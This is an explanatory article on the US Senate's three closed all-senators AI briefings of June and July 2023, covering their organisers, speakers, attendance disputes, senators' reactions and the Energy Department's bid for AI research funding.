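# The US Senate's all-senators briefings on AI, June and July 2023

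## Why the briefings were called, and the first session on 13 June 2023

In June and July 2023 the United States Senate held three closed briefings on artificial intelligence (AI), each open to all 100 senators. Four senators organised them: Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader; Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico; and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. A professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave the first, a general introduction to the technology, on 13 June. The second, on 11 July, was a classified session on national security, and the third, on 26 July, covered the future of AI. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*, Schumer called them the first all-senators briefings on AI. The four senators later held a series of expert discussions that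 autumn and published a policy roadmap in May 2024.

### A Senate with catching up to do

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It could hold a convincing conversation or write computer code from a short request, and public attention to AI rose sharply, as Federal Times recounted in *Senators plan briefings on AI to learn more about risks* (2023). Schumer promised bipartisan legislation in April 2023. By mid-May he had met at least 100 experts, according to Michigan Public's *Congress wants to regulate AI*, and was circulating an outline of a law under which independent experts would test AI systems before release.

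Two Senate committees held hearings on AI on 16 May, which the law firm Gibson Dunn summarised in *Oversight of AI* (2023). At the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, played a statement that an AI system had written and voiced in imitation of him. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then asked for a new agency to license the most capable systems. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted safety testing like that required by the Food and Drug Administration, while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular risky uses over rules for AI in general. The other hearing, in the Homeland Security committee, concerned the government's own algorithms, including one in Idaho that had wrongly cut people off from disability support. Nearly everyone at the two hearings agreed that AI needed regulation, but they disagreed about what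 kind and how much.

Choosing between a licensing agency and use-by-use rules requires some understanding of the technology, which several senators said they lacked. "I've got to get educated," Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, told Michigan Public shortly before the hearing. Mark Warner, who chaired the intelligence committee, said at an industry event on 6 June that AI reminded him of "cyber" 15 or 20 years earlier, when people on government programmes added the word to their proposals in the hope of more money. Rounds said at the same event that he wanted senators to reach a common understanding of what "AI" and "machine learning" meant. The confusion could be expensive. Federal Times noted that the Defense Department was requesting $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2024 alone.

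These admissions came from senators already working on AI, so they are weak evidence of what other senators knew. It would be surprising, though, if the others knew more.

### The working group

The four organisers, known as the AI working group, first met in Schumer's office on 17 May, the day after Altman testified. Bloomberg Government's September profile, *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, describes their backgrounds and views on AI. Young had been Schumer's main Republican partner on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised American semiconductor manufacturing, and he worried that AI could help someone design a biological weapon. Rounds had been the top Republican on the Armed Services cybersecurity panel since 2017. He also had a personal reason for optimism about AI, because he credited AI-informed cancer treatment with extending his late wife's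 life by about five months. Heinrich, an engineer, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019.

The group had to include both parties because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. With the majority leader among its four members, it could also look like an attempt to take AI away from the committees that would normally handle it. Rounds told Axios, in *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* (2023), that the group was "not taking ownership of the concept". The 2024 roadmap of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group contains a similar assurance that the four meant to complement the committees, because AI does not fit within the jurisdiction of any one of them.

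Education was part of the plan from the start. *Schumer meets with bipartisan group of senators to build a coalition* (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2023) reports that after the first meeting Heinrich spoke of raising the level of understanding "for the entire body" and of bringing in experts. House members were briefed slightly earlier. Altman took part in two briefings with them in the week of his Senate testimony, one of which included Speaker Kevin McCarthy and the minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries.

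### How a briefing differs from a hearing

A committee hearing is a public proceeding of one committee or subcommittee. Witnesses testify, members question them in turn, and the committee publishes the record, so anyone can check what Altman promised at his hearing and who pressed him on it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record of that hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2023), also lists the room, the time, and the senators present, and it includes letters from outsiders such as the company Stability AI and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union.

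An all-senators briefing is open to every senator, whatever their committees, but closed to the press and the public, and it produces no testimony or transcript. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, call the three sessions "off-the-record". Newspapers sometimes failed to distinguish briefings from hearings. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Schumer to host closed-door briefings on AI for senators* (2023) uses "briefings" in its headline and "hearings" in its text.

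The format suits beginners because a senator can ask what a neural network is without the question being reported on the news. It also briefs members of all the committees involved at once, which is useful for a subject that cuts across a dozen of them. In a speech on 21 June about his wider plans for AI policy, Schumer said that committees should go on holding hearings but that hearings "won't be enough", because AI would have changed into something new by the time Congress acted (Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* reports the speech). Outsiders cannot judge whether the teaching was any good, because the public knows about the sessions only from announcements beforehand and from what participants chose to tell reporters or the Senate afterwards.

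### The letter of 6 June and the order of the sessions

The working group announced the series on 6 June in a Dear Colleague letter, an open letter from members of Congress to their colleagues. Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) called recent advances "astounding", citing examples from helping paralysed people walk to letting anyone program a computer. They also warned of effects on national security, schools and jobs. They promised three "Senators-only" briefings, each built around a question.

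The first question was where AI is today, including what it can do and where people already use it. The second was what the frontier of AI is and how the United States could keep its lead, looking about ten years ahead. The third, for a classified session, was how the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies use AI and what they know about adversaries' use of it. The letter listed no speakers or dates. None of the questions was about what rules Congress should write, although Schumer had been promising legislation since April. The briefings were meant to give senators the background to debate those rules later.

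Axios wrote in *Senators to hold AI briefings* (2023) that a classified session brought "a new level of seriousness" to the effort, but that consequential policymaking would still be difficult.

The four had written that all three briefings would take place "this work period", meaning the current stretch of Senate business between two recesses. By the day of the first session, Schumer (2023) was saying in *Artificial Intelligence*, a floor speech, that the other two would take place in July, still with the future of AI ahead of national security. Then, in *Schumer Dear Colleague On Upcoming Work Period*, a letter of 9 July, Schumer (2023) told senators that the classified briefing on national security would take place that Tuesday, which moved it from last to second.

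| Subject | Place in the June letter | When it took place |
|---|---|---|
| The state of AI today | First | First, 13 June |
| The frontier of AI and American leadership | Second | Third, 26 July |
| Military and intelligence use, and adversaries' AI (classified) | Third | Second, 11 July |

Schumer gave no reason for the swap in the July letter, or later that week when he went through the sessions in their actual order in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*. The likeliest explanation is that the sessions were swapped to fit the speakers' schedules, though this is a guess. The final session had three presenters and a moderator from four different institutions, and Schumer named them only in mid-July.

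On 6 June Schumer said that the series would "culminate" in the classified briefing, and later accounts kept this description even though the order had changed. Nearly a year later, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap still described three briefings "culminating in" that session, and an analysis in Lawfare describes the briefings as "resulting in" it. The group may have meant that the classified session was the most important, but it was not the last, and anyone who relies on the roadmap alone will place it at the end of July.

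### "AI 101"

The first session, titled "Where is AI today?", began at 3:30 p.m. on Tuesday 13 June, according to Edgerton (2023), in *US Senators to Receive Briefing on AI Tuesday Afternoon*. Several senators were worried about elections. Blumenthal told Fox News (2023) that his fear of deepfakes and cloned voices was ten out of ten, and JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, expected entirely invented videos of Donald Trump or Joe Biden to go viral and change votes.

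The senators' first lesson came from a scientist, Antonio Torralba, who works on computer vision (getting machines to interpret images), machine learning and human visual perception. He heads MIT's faculty of artificial intelligence and decision-making, a post that Schumer shortened on the Senate floor to "head of AI at MIT". He had also led MIT's side of its joint laboratory with IBM, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Antonio Torralba*. MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future* describes an earlier policy conference that he opened with a primer on the state of the field. An academic was an easier choice to defend for a first lesson than the head of a company that Congress was thinking of regulating.

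That morning Schumer announced four topics: AI's capabilities, applications, limitations and challenges. The last two were a slight change of tone from the June letter, which had promised an account of "many exciting recent developments".

The public record does not show how Torralba divided his time among the four, which examples he chose or what senators asked him. The Washington Examiner reported in *‘AI 101’ briefing draws strong interest from senators* that attendees called the session "AI 101", the American name for a first university course, and described it as a start. In April 2026, MIT arranged an event for congressional staff, also called "AI 101", that covered key terms, how developers train models, and examples of how models fail. It offers only a hint about the 2023 session, because a different professor taught it to a different audience.

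John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told reporters after the session that the consensus was that AI "can make our lives better if it doesn't kill us first", and that most senators wanted to understand it better. Schumer said that the "thirst for knowledge is deep and strong". Four weeks earlier, at the Altman hearing, Kennedy had asked each witness to name two or three reforms.

Schumer gave a longer account on the Senate floor the next day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Vital All-Senators Briefing*. He reported a strong turnout from both parties and described the mood as "a mix of urgency and humility", urgency because AI was developing so fast and humility because it was so complex. He was praising an event he had hosted, and nobody outside the room can check his description, but it fits what Hawley, Warner and Rounds had been telling reporters for weeks.

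### The black box

In the same speech Schumer singled out "explainability", the challenge of making the inner workings of AI understandable, which he said had come up in his discussions with experts. He did not say that Torralba had taught it, so the speech is poor evidence of what the lesson contained.

The problem comes from the way engineers build these systems. In an ordinary program a person writes the rules, so if a tax calculator gives an odd answer, a programmer can look for the faulty line. A system like ChatGPT is a neural network, a huge web of simple calculations that depend on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer has the network predict the next piece of text in example after example, measures the error each time, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds the predictions become very good, but nobody chose the numbers, and in general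 no single number stands for a rule that a person could read.

Engineers call such a system a black box, which is slightly misleading because its developers can print out every number and follow every multiplication. But they mostly cannot use that arithmetic to explain why the system gave one answer and not another. Schumer was describing this when he said that even top developers lacked a firm grip on how the technology works.

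Secrecy is a separate problem. The Idahoans who lost disability support could not challenge the decision because the state's system was proprietary and they had no access to it. A court can fix that by ordering disclosure. But if the system is a large neural network, disclosure would produce a very long list of numbers that would not by themselves explain the decision.

Schumer's own example, at a press conference on 21 June, concerned yet another issue, the sources of an AI system's answer. He imagined a system recommending a diet with a lot of hot dogs in it, and said that people would want to know if the words came from an advertisement by Oscar Mayer, a maker of hot dogs. Rev's *Chuck Schumer Talks About the Importance of Understanding AI* (2023) has the transcript. Sources matter, and they are hard to identify for a system that has blended an enormous amount of text, but a list of them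 would not explain how the network arrived at its advice. Schumer himself called the example "facile".

Rounds seems to have taken away a simpler picture. He told Bloomberg Government that the briefings should make senators comfortable with AI so that "it's not a boogeyman", since it is a machine "that is programmed". This is fair enough as reassurance, but it leaves out the difficulty that people program the training procedure, and the training produces the behaviour.

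The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later wrote that an opaque system "may be unacceptable" where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated decision was made.

### Torralba's silence, and the case for moving faster

Torralba does not seem to have published an account of the afternoon. In an interview two years later, Ara's *Antonio Torralba* (2025), he talked about AI and regulation without mentioning the Senate. He thought that fear of AI tools was unhelpful because it keeps people from learning about them, and that regulation without funding to help developers comply is a hindrance. He also said that systems like ChatGPT, though artificial, "can also be studied as natural objects". This is a good way to think about the black box, because researchers learn about a trained network much as biologists learn about an animal, by experiment. It is not known whether he put it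 that way to the senators.

Criticism of the lesson itself is hard to find, probably because the critics were not in the room. People did object to learning first and legislating afterwards. On the day of Torralba's session, another Judiciary panel held a hearing on AI and human rights, and Axios (2023) reported that some experts said viable policy solutions were already within reach. Don Beyer, a Democratic House member from Virginia, had told Axios in May that he expected separate bills on issues such as bias and privacy, because big comprehensive bills are so hard to pass. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, did not expect Congress to act quickly and thought executive action by the White House was the better option.

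The strength of the objection depends on the bill. Legislators don't need to understand neural networks to require campaign advertisements to disclose cloned voices, and Blumenthal was already saying that consumers deserved to know when they were hearing one. But the licensing agency Altman proposed would have to decide which systems are capable enough to need a licence and what counts as evidence that one is safe. A legislator who has never had the black-box problem explained is poorly prepared to write that law. Schumer wanted comprehensive legislation, so he held the briefings first. He told reporters after the session that he would get into the specifics of legislation in the autumn.

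## The classified session on 11 July 2023

The second briefing was scheduled for 3 p.m. on Tuesday 11 July in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) at the Capitol, according to Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday* (2023). A SCIF is a secured room for discussing classified information. Five senior officials briefed the senators, whereas one professor had taught the June session. Schumer thanked the officials by name on the Senate floor on 12 July, according to the Congressional Record (2023).

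### The briefers and their subjects

Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, coordinated the American intelligence agencies, so she was the obvious person to describe what other countries were doing with AI. Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, was the second-ranking official at the Pentagon.

Craig Martell was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer. Joe Manchin, who chaired the Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee, had said at a hearing in April that Martell's office had two jobs, to improve the department's data and to get the department to adopt AI tools (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications*, 2023). The two are related because a machine-learning system trained on poor data gives poor results.

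Vice Admiral Frank "Trey" Whitworth directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. Sorting large numbers of images is a natural use for computer vision, the field of Antonio Torralba, who taught the June session. The fifth briefer, Arati Prabhakar, directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary guidelines.

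Reuters' phrase "White House AI briefing" is a little misleading, because Prabhakar was the only one of the five who worked at the White House. *Senate to receive classified brief on AI threats and national security* (Elkind, 2023) lists all five but mistakenly places Haines in the Defense Department.

The agenda kept the two subjects from the June letter, American use of AI and adversaries' use of it. On the Senate floor the day before, Schumer added a third, what the country could do to keep its advantages (Congressional Record, 10 July 2023). Federal Times had named China and Russia as examples of the adversaries.

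On the morning of the session, Schumer argued that national security might be the most consequential issue AI would affect. He warned about autocrats, foreign adversaries and "domestic rogue actors" who wanted political chaos or money (Congressional Record, 11 July 2023). He also hoped AI would help predict attacks on the United States, strengthen cyber security and protect elections.

### What is known of the contents

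Very little is publicly known about what was said in the session. Rounds told Fox News (2023) that the panel explained how the military was using AI and which adversary capabilities the country had to worry about, which roughly matched the announced agenda. Schumer said that Republican colleagues had described "a real back-and-forth" rather than officials reading from a piece of paper. The senators who spoke to reporters did not name a particular weapon, programme or foreign system in their published remarks.

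Senators also differed on how detailed the session was. In The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing* (2023), Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, described it as "at a 30,000-foot level" and more of an introduction. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, told Fox News that he probably had a "more granular understanding" of American and foreign capacities. Both could be right, since a broad overview can still fill in details for someone who already knows the outline, but it is hard to tell from outside how much secret material the officials presented.

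SiliconANGLE's *US senators sound slightly overwhelmed at first-ever classified briefing on artificial intelligence* (2023) is poor evidence of what happened in the SCIF. It reports that much of the talk concerned "keeping Americans safe", including fighting misinformation and protecting elections. But Schumer had used that phrase and mentioned elections in his public speech that morning, and the article quotes other lines from the same speech.

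Earlier public hearings give a better idea of the subject, though they don't show what the five officials said in July. At the April hearing, Rounds said that AI was helping military cyber teams analyse network patterns across thousands of data points in real time. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the military, complained that the Pentagon could not use any cutting-edge large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) on its secret or top-secret networks. Sankar had a commercial interest in changing this.

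Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, told the same hearing that China and Russia were pursuing military AI. He added that AI lacks the "conventional intelligence signatures" that distinguish benign from malicious use. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a building full of computers looks much the same whether they are training a translation system or a targeting system. So even a classified estimate of another country's AI could be quite uncertain.

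The technology can also fail in ways that matter to an army. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021) records that in March 2019 Peter Highnam, deputy director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, showed senators two pictures of a panda. They looked alike to a person, but one had a faint pattern of noise added to it, which led a highly trained system to classify the panda as a gibbon with high certainty. He also described how a small sticker on a stop sign made a system read it as a speed limit sign. Highnam compared such patterns to a new form of camouflage for an enemy who can find them.

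### How much of a first

In his letter of 9 July, Schumer called the session the "first-ever classified all-senators briefing on national security and AI". That claim covers only classified AI briefings for the whole Senate, but other versions were broader. Reuters called it the first classified Senate briefing on AI, omitting "all-senators", as Schumer did on the Senate floor on 12 July. Hodge (2023), writing for Salon in June, had already attributed to him the much broader claim that Congress had never had a classified briefing on AI. In its opening sentence, SiliconANGLE wrongly called the session the first AI briefing of any kind, although Torralba had given one four weeks earlier.

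Schumer's narrow version is plausible. He led the Senate, so he was in a good position to know about earlier briefings for all its members, and the two Republicans in the working group later put their names to a similar claim. The roadmap of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group uses the slightly more careful wording "focused solely on AI", which allows for earlier all-senators briefings on other subjects, such as China, in which AI came up.

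The broader versions of the claim depend on what Senate committees and the House had heard in private, and the articles that make them give no evidence about this. Senate committees had been studying military AI in public for years. DARPA's Highnam appeared in 2019 alongside the heads of two other Pentagon technology offices, and Martell testified before the House Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation in the 2023–24 Congress. Committees can also hear about AI in private. Rounds opened a public hearing on AI in March 2025 by saying that his subcommittee had just heard from experts in closed session (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025). That was well after the 2023 briefing, so it does not refute even Hodge's version. A classified committee briefing on AI before July 2023 would refute Hodge's version, but it would not refute Schumer's claim.

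So the new element was the audience. This matters for interpreting the reactions, because five of the senators whom reporters quoted afterwards (Ernst, Heinrich, Peters, Rounds and Schmitt) had attended the 2019 hearing or the April 2023 one, and were not the beginners for whom the working group had designed the series. Rounds himself made this distinction when he spoke of members who did not specialise in the subject, saying that the session "woke them up" to how deeply AI was embedded in American defences.

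### How many senators came

Schumer and Rounds gave different numbers.

| Session | Schumer's figure | Rounds's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | "Close to 70" | None found |
| 11 July | "Roughly 70" | 59 |

Schumer gave no attendance figure the day after the June session and supplied one only four weeks later. He then called the July turnout "even better than the first". Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says* also gives about 70 for July, but it was reporting on Schumer's speech, so the number may have come from him.

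A difference of about eleven senators is too large to be rounding. Senators come and go during long meetings, so Rounds may have had a count from one moment while Schumer was estimating everyone who came at any point. Or Schumer may have estimated high because he had organised the event. Rounds had also organised it and had the same reason to want a high number, so his lower, more exact figure is somewhat more believable, at least as a minimum.

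Schumer's June figure and Rounds's July figure don't show that interest had fallen, because the two men may have counted differently. Schumer's own two figures are too vague and too close together to show that it had risen. On either count, a majority of the Senate attended and at least a quarter did not. Schumer urged colleagues "who couldn't make the first two briefings" to attend the third, which suggests that some had missed both.

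### How worried they were

The Hill reported that senators left with increased concerns about the risks of AI. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said he was "more concerned than ever" that the country faced significant challenges. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, told Fox News that from a military perspective the matter was "very existential because China's playing for keeps". NewsNation's *US Congress has briefing to discuss risks, benefits of AI* also quoted him as saying that the United States was ahead, though China "isn't too far behind".

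Other senators came out fairly calm. "I didn't walk out more concerned," Kaine said, though he thought all senators were already very concerned about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, felt good about the American position and wanted the country to keep doing everything "better and faster than China". Rounds left without new worries about competitiveness. The Hill's summary therefore holds for only some of the senators, and Kaine contradicts it outright.

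Much of the disagreement was about tone. Schmitt and Ernst both thought the United States was ahead and had to keep moving, but one found this alarming and the other found it reassuring. The senators did not divide by party, since there was a Democrat and a Republican on each side.

Young, by contrast, saw "mostly the acceleration of existing threats", and his first example was that AI would let more people make harmful weapons or substances. This danger comes from individuals and small groups as much as from China, and winning a race against China would not remove it. He also mentioned the risk of falling behind in the technology, and thought a failure of imagination might be the biggest risk. Still, he said that the more he learned, the more reassured he was that his colleagues and key members of the Biden administration were taking AI seriously.

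Several senators talked about matters with no obvious connection to the classified agenda. Heinrich explained that chatbots predict what sounds like a good response and "are not built to tell you the truth". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also feared systems that sound sensible while giving one wrong answer after another. Kaine brought up the misuse of data and "tremendous intellectual property concerns", and Marco Rubio, the top Republican on the Intelligence Committee, talked about preparing workers for a transition. The officials may have covered some of this, or reporters may have asked about AI in general. Kennedy repeated his joke from June, so his remark doesn't show what he learned in July.

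### Whether to write rules

The senators also disagreed about regulation. Coons said that the Senate "needs to legislate", but he did not yet see a bipartisan consensus on how. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, wanted a much smaller step, letting people know when political material is AI-generated. She did not think Congress could deal with many of the other uses of AI yet.

The Republicans were more hesitant. Mike Lee of Utah did not want to ignore the risks or "squelch" the technology through regulation. Mullin thought Congress tends to overreact and asked it not to do so yet, though he also wanted to keep AI out of adversaries' hands. Kennedy told NewsNation that he was reluctant to regulate for now but had an open mind. Rubio said he was not opposed to regulation, but did not know enough about AI "to even understand what it is we're trying to regulate". The one role he could suggest was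 to put into law how the government itself uses AI, for example in defence.

Heinrich said that AI did not feel "particularly partisan". The six senators quoted by reporters did not split by party over the threat, but on regulation the two Democrats wanted at least some law and the four Republicans urged caution. The sample is small, and reporters chose whom to quote.

On 12 July, Schumer argued that if one company adopts guardrails voluntarily and a competitor refuses, the first company comes under pressure, "political or, more importantly, economic", and decides that it can't have guardrails either. Suppose, for example, that one developer spends three months testing whether its chatbot will help someone make a poison, while a rival releases a similar product at once. The rival wins customers, which gives the first developer a reason to cut its testing to one month next time, even if neither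 company wants a dangerous product. A law that requires both to test removes the advantage of skipping it, and Schumer concluded that only government could do this. He added that there would be rogue actors, unscrupulous companies and foreign adversaries even if most developers had good intentions.

Schumer said the briefing had "made clear" the need for government, but he had already believed in it. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, the 21 June speech that set out his aims for AI policy, he had said that companies might not adopt guardrails if their competitors were not forced to. The speech also contains the line about rogue actors, in nearly the same words. The officials may have strengthened his view.

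Schumer's argument depends on guardrails costing a company more than they earn it, but sometimes they earn more. A bank choosing an AI system will prefer one that doesn't invent account balances, so competition pushes developers towards reliability. The argument is much stronger when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, such as poisoning victims or a candidate in a faked video, because they can't respond by refusing to buy the product.

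Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, took a more relaxed view in the Financial Times on the day of the briefing. He urged companies to lead with transparency and thought there was time for both the technology and the guardrails to develop. On 21 July, several leading companies made voluntary safety commitments. Warner (2023) said three days later that these could shape norms among developers, but that less capable models were also open to misuse and that many capable open-source models would benefit from similar commitments. The commitments are consistent with Schumer's prediction that companies would abandon such promises under pressure. A developer that had made no promises could also be the competitor in his example.

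Rubio had raised a harder problem for Schumer's argument the day before the speech. He said Congress can bind the government and American companies, but "some other country will still develop the capability". Schumer reasoned that a careful company loses ground to a careless one. The same might be true of countries, and no government has authority over them all to set the rules.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Hirono's labels for political material would still help American voters if China had no such rule, and Congress can require foreign companies to follow American law when they sell in the United States. But a domestic law cannot stop a foreign army from building an AI weapon. Rubio was still a little too pessimistic about that case, because advanced AI needs specialised chips, which are physical goods that a government can stop at the border. Matheny had recommended in April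 that the United States control exports of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Export controls can slow another country's AI development, but they can't make it adopt safety rules.

After the briefing, Schumer told reporters he wanted legislation in "not years and not days and weeks, but months". He said Congress had to act before authoritarian governments and bad actors got ahead, but that the subject was too complicated to rush. His timeline was optimistic, given that Coons, who wanted a law, could see no consensus on one. Ten months later the working group published a roadmap rather than a comprehensive bill. The annual defence authorisation bill offered an earlier opportunity, as both parties' leaders hoped to bring it to the Senate floor that month. On the morning of the briefing, Schumer had said he hoped senators could agree on AI measures as they took it up.

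## The third session on 26 July 2023: federal research and the future of AI

The last briefing took place on Wednesday 26 July, shortly before the August recess. According to the Congressional Record, Schumer announced it on the Senate floor on 13 July and promised that "federal researchers and developers" would explain where AI was headed. The senators had already heard from officials who use AI for defence and intelligence, and now heard from agencies that carry out or fund AI research.

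### The panel

Rick Stevens ran computing research at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and simulating them takes some of the fastest computers in the world. Manchin told a hearing in September 2023 that the department had been a key investor in AI since the 1960s (Rev, 2023).

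Sethuraman Panchanathan directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities. The NSF hoped for a larger role in AI. That month, Heinrich and Rounds introduced a bill to create a National AI Research Resource, with the NSF as lead agency, to give American researchers computing power and data (Ambrose, 2023). Kathleen Fisher led the Information Innovation Office at DARPA, which pays universities and companies to do risky computing research for the Pentagon.

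José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University in Rounds's home state, moderated the session. She had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, as she mentioned in a *Written Statement* to one of the autumn forums. Rounds invited her to moderate, according to his office's news release, which the university published as *DSU President Moderates AI Briefing for All Senators* (2023).

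Press accounts add a fourth speaker, Geri Richmond, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and innovation. The Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer’s third briefing on AI* (2023) and Ambrose's article both list her, but Schumer left her out even when he read the list of speakers on the morning of the session. She was probably a late addition, which would give the Energy Department two of the four presenters.

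### What came out of the room

Neither Schumer nor Rounds seems to have given an attendance figure for this session. Schumer called the earlier briefings "well-attended", but he also acknowledged that his colleagues were busy and asked them to "please try to make the time". The Senate was working on the annual defence bill that week, so turnout may well have been lower than before.

The fullest public summary of the discussion is one sentence from Blumenthal, who told the Washington Examiner that the panel had covered AI's "tremendous positive benefits" and the many forms it takes, but "overwhelmingly the need to invest" and to give the federal government a part in it. His sentence does not mention risks, but the panel may have discussed them. Schumer had spoken of "real risks" when he announced the session, and Griffiths said afterwards that she had wanted to help explain AI's challenges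 as well as its capabilities. The Examiner may also have published only part of what Blumenthal said.

The evidence for this session is better than for the other two because some of its material was already in print. Taylor (2023) writes in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* that Energy Department staff drew on a 200-page report from the national laboratories in their congressional briefings, including this one. Taylor does not say which parts they used.

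### The laboratories' six areas

*Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023) proposed six areas in which the department should develop AI. The report came out of a series of workshops in 2022, and Stevens was one of its six lead organisers.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Surrogate models | A fast imitation of a fusion simulation, over 5,000 times quicker than the original |
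| Foundation models | A language model that extracts every recorded property of a material from millions of documents |
| Property inference and inverse design | Predicting whether a molecule is toxic, or finding a non-toxic one that is liquid at room temperature |
| Design, prediction and control of complex systems | Tuning a particle accelerator while it runs, when switching experiments can take hours of work by hand |
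| Autonomous discovery | Robots that make new materials under the direction of an AI system |
| Programming and software engineering | Adapting scientific programs to a new type of computer |

Surrogate models are probably the least familiar of these. An ordinary fusion simulation predicts how a very hot, electrically charged gas will move by solving physical equations step by step, which takes a supercomputer a long time. To build a surrogate, researchers run the simulation many times from different starting conditions and train a neural network on the results. The network can then estimate the outcome for a new starting condition without solving the equations.

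Carter and colleagues expected surrogates to make climate models at least a thousand times faster. Scientists could then run a huge number of forecasts in the time one takes now and use the spread to judge how uncertain the prediction is. But a surrogate can be badly wrong in conditions unlike those it was trained on, possibly with no sign of the error. The black-box problem that Schumer described in June applies here too. Taylor quotes the laboratories' admission that it "confounds our ability to validate the results".

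Inverse design starts from the properties a scientist wants and searches for something that has them. The obvious use is medicine, and Carter and colleagues imagined going from a new biological threat to a deployed treatment in several weeks. But a program that can search for non-toxic molecules needs only a small change to search for toxic ones.

Major refurbishment programmes for American nuclear warheads run about three and a half years behind schedule on average. The laboratories suggested training a model on the entire archive of historical and current weapons data and having it propose a detailed design from a set of requirements. Human experts would then take over the design and revise it.

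Most of these examples were plans, though the fusion surrogate already existed. Taylor, citing the report, said a foundation model for science would take a "moonshot" level of effort.

### Stevens's proposal

The laboratories presented their plan partly as a successor to the Exascale Computing Project, a $1.8 billion programme that was about to end. An exascale computer performs a billion billion calculations a second. In 2022 the department's first, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was more powerful than the next four machines in the world ranking combined. The project had employed over 1,000 people, and its staff were anxious about what would come next.

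Stevens had described the proposal to the department's Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, almost certainly before the Senate session. The committee's agenda (2023) lists him as speaking about the report on the morning of 13 June, a few hours before Torralba taught the first briefing. Taylor, writing in August, placed the remarks only at "a recent meeting", so they can read like a comment on the Senate session. They show what Stevens hoped to persuade Congress of six weeks before he addressed the whole Senate, although he may have put it differently there.

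He told the committee that the new effort "could be several times or more the scale" of the exascale project. At three times the cost, it would come to $5.4 billion. In September he went further, telling the Senate Energy Committee that the country needed a project similar in scale and investment to the Manhattan Project (Stevens, 2023, *Testimony of Rick Stevens*).

Stevens said in September that government scientists should use commercial systems such as ChatGPT wherever those were the best tool, but that this would not be enough, because companies would never train their models deeply on the laboratories' own experimental data, some of which is secret. Scientists running a dangerous or expensive facility also need to know what data a model was trained on and how far they can trust it, and some work has to be done on secure computers.

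The argument about data is the strongest of the three, because a company cannot train on data it is not allowed to access. The laboratories' argument about computing power is weaker. Carter and colleagues wrote that Frontier and a second machine, Aurora, would together have nearly five times the capacity of the system on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, then its most advanced model. But OpenAI had exclusive use of its system for months, whereas Frontier had over 1,500 users and 240 active projects by September, according to the advisory committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) for that month. The department would have had to displace many of them to train one very large model.

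Stevens told the committee that only the department and its nuclear weapons agency could develop AI responsibly for science, energy and national security. But he thought the department was "probably not the right organization" to take charge of monitoring and regulating AI. In September he offered a middle course, in which the department would work out how to measure the risks of AI models and pass the methods to whoever regulated them. David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, made a similar offer at the same hearing, according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023).

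The history of nuclear regulation supports this division of labour. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics complained that promoting it weakened the regulation. Congress split the commission up in 1974, and its research side later became part of the Energy Department. An agency racing to build powerful AI while also licensing it would have much the same problem.

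### Advice from agencies that want money

Blumenthal heard "overwhelmingly the need to invest" from a panel whose agencies would receive much of the investment.

Congress had just capped federal spending, and both chambers were proposing to cut the Energy Department's computing research programme by about 5 percent, to just over $1 billion. The proposed AI project would not fit into that budget. Stevens told the advisory committee that he hoped for a special appropriation, perhaps in a follow-up to the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee's chair, Dan Reed, called emergency money "the only viable strategy". Schumer, who hosted the briefing, was planning that follow-up, which made him the department's best hope of getting the money. According to the committee's June *Meeting Minutes* (2023), Asmeret Berhe, the head of the department's Office of Science, told members that Schumer's package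 highlighted the department's potential.

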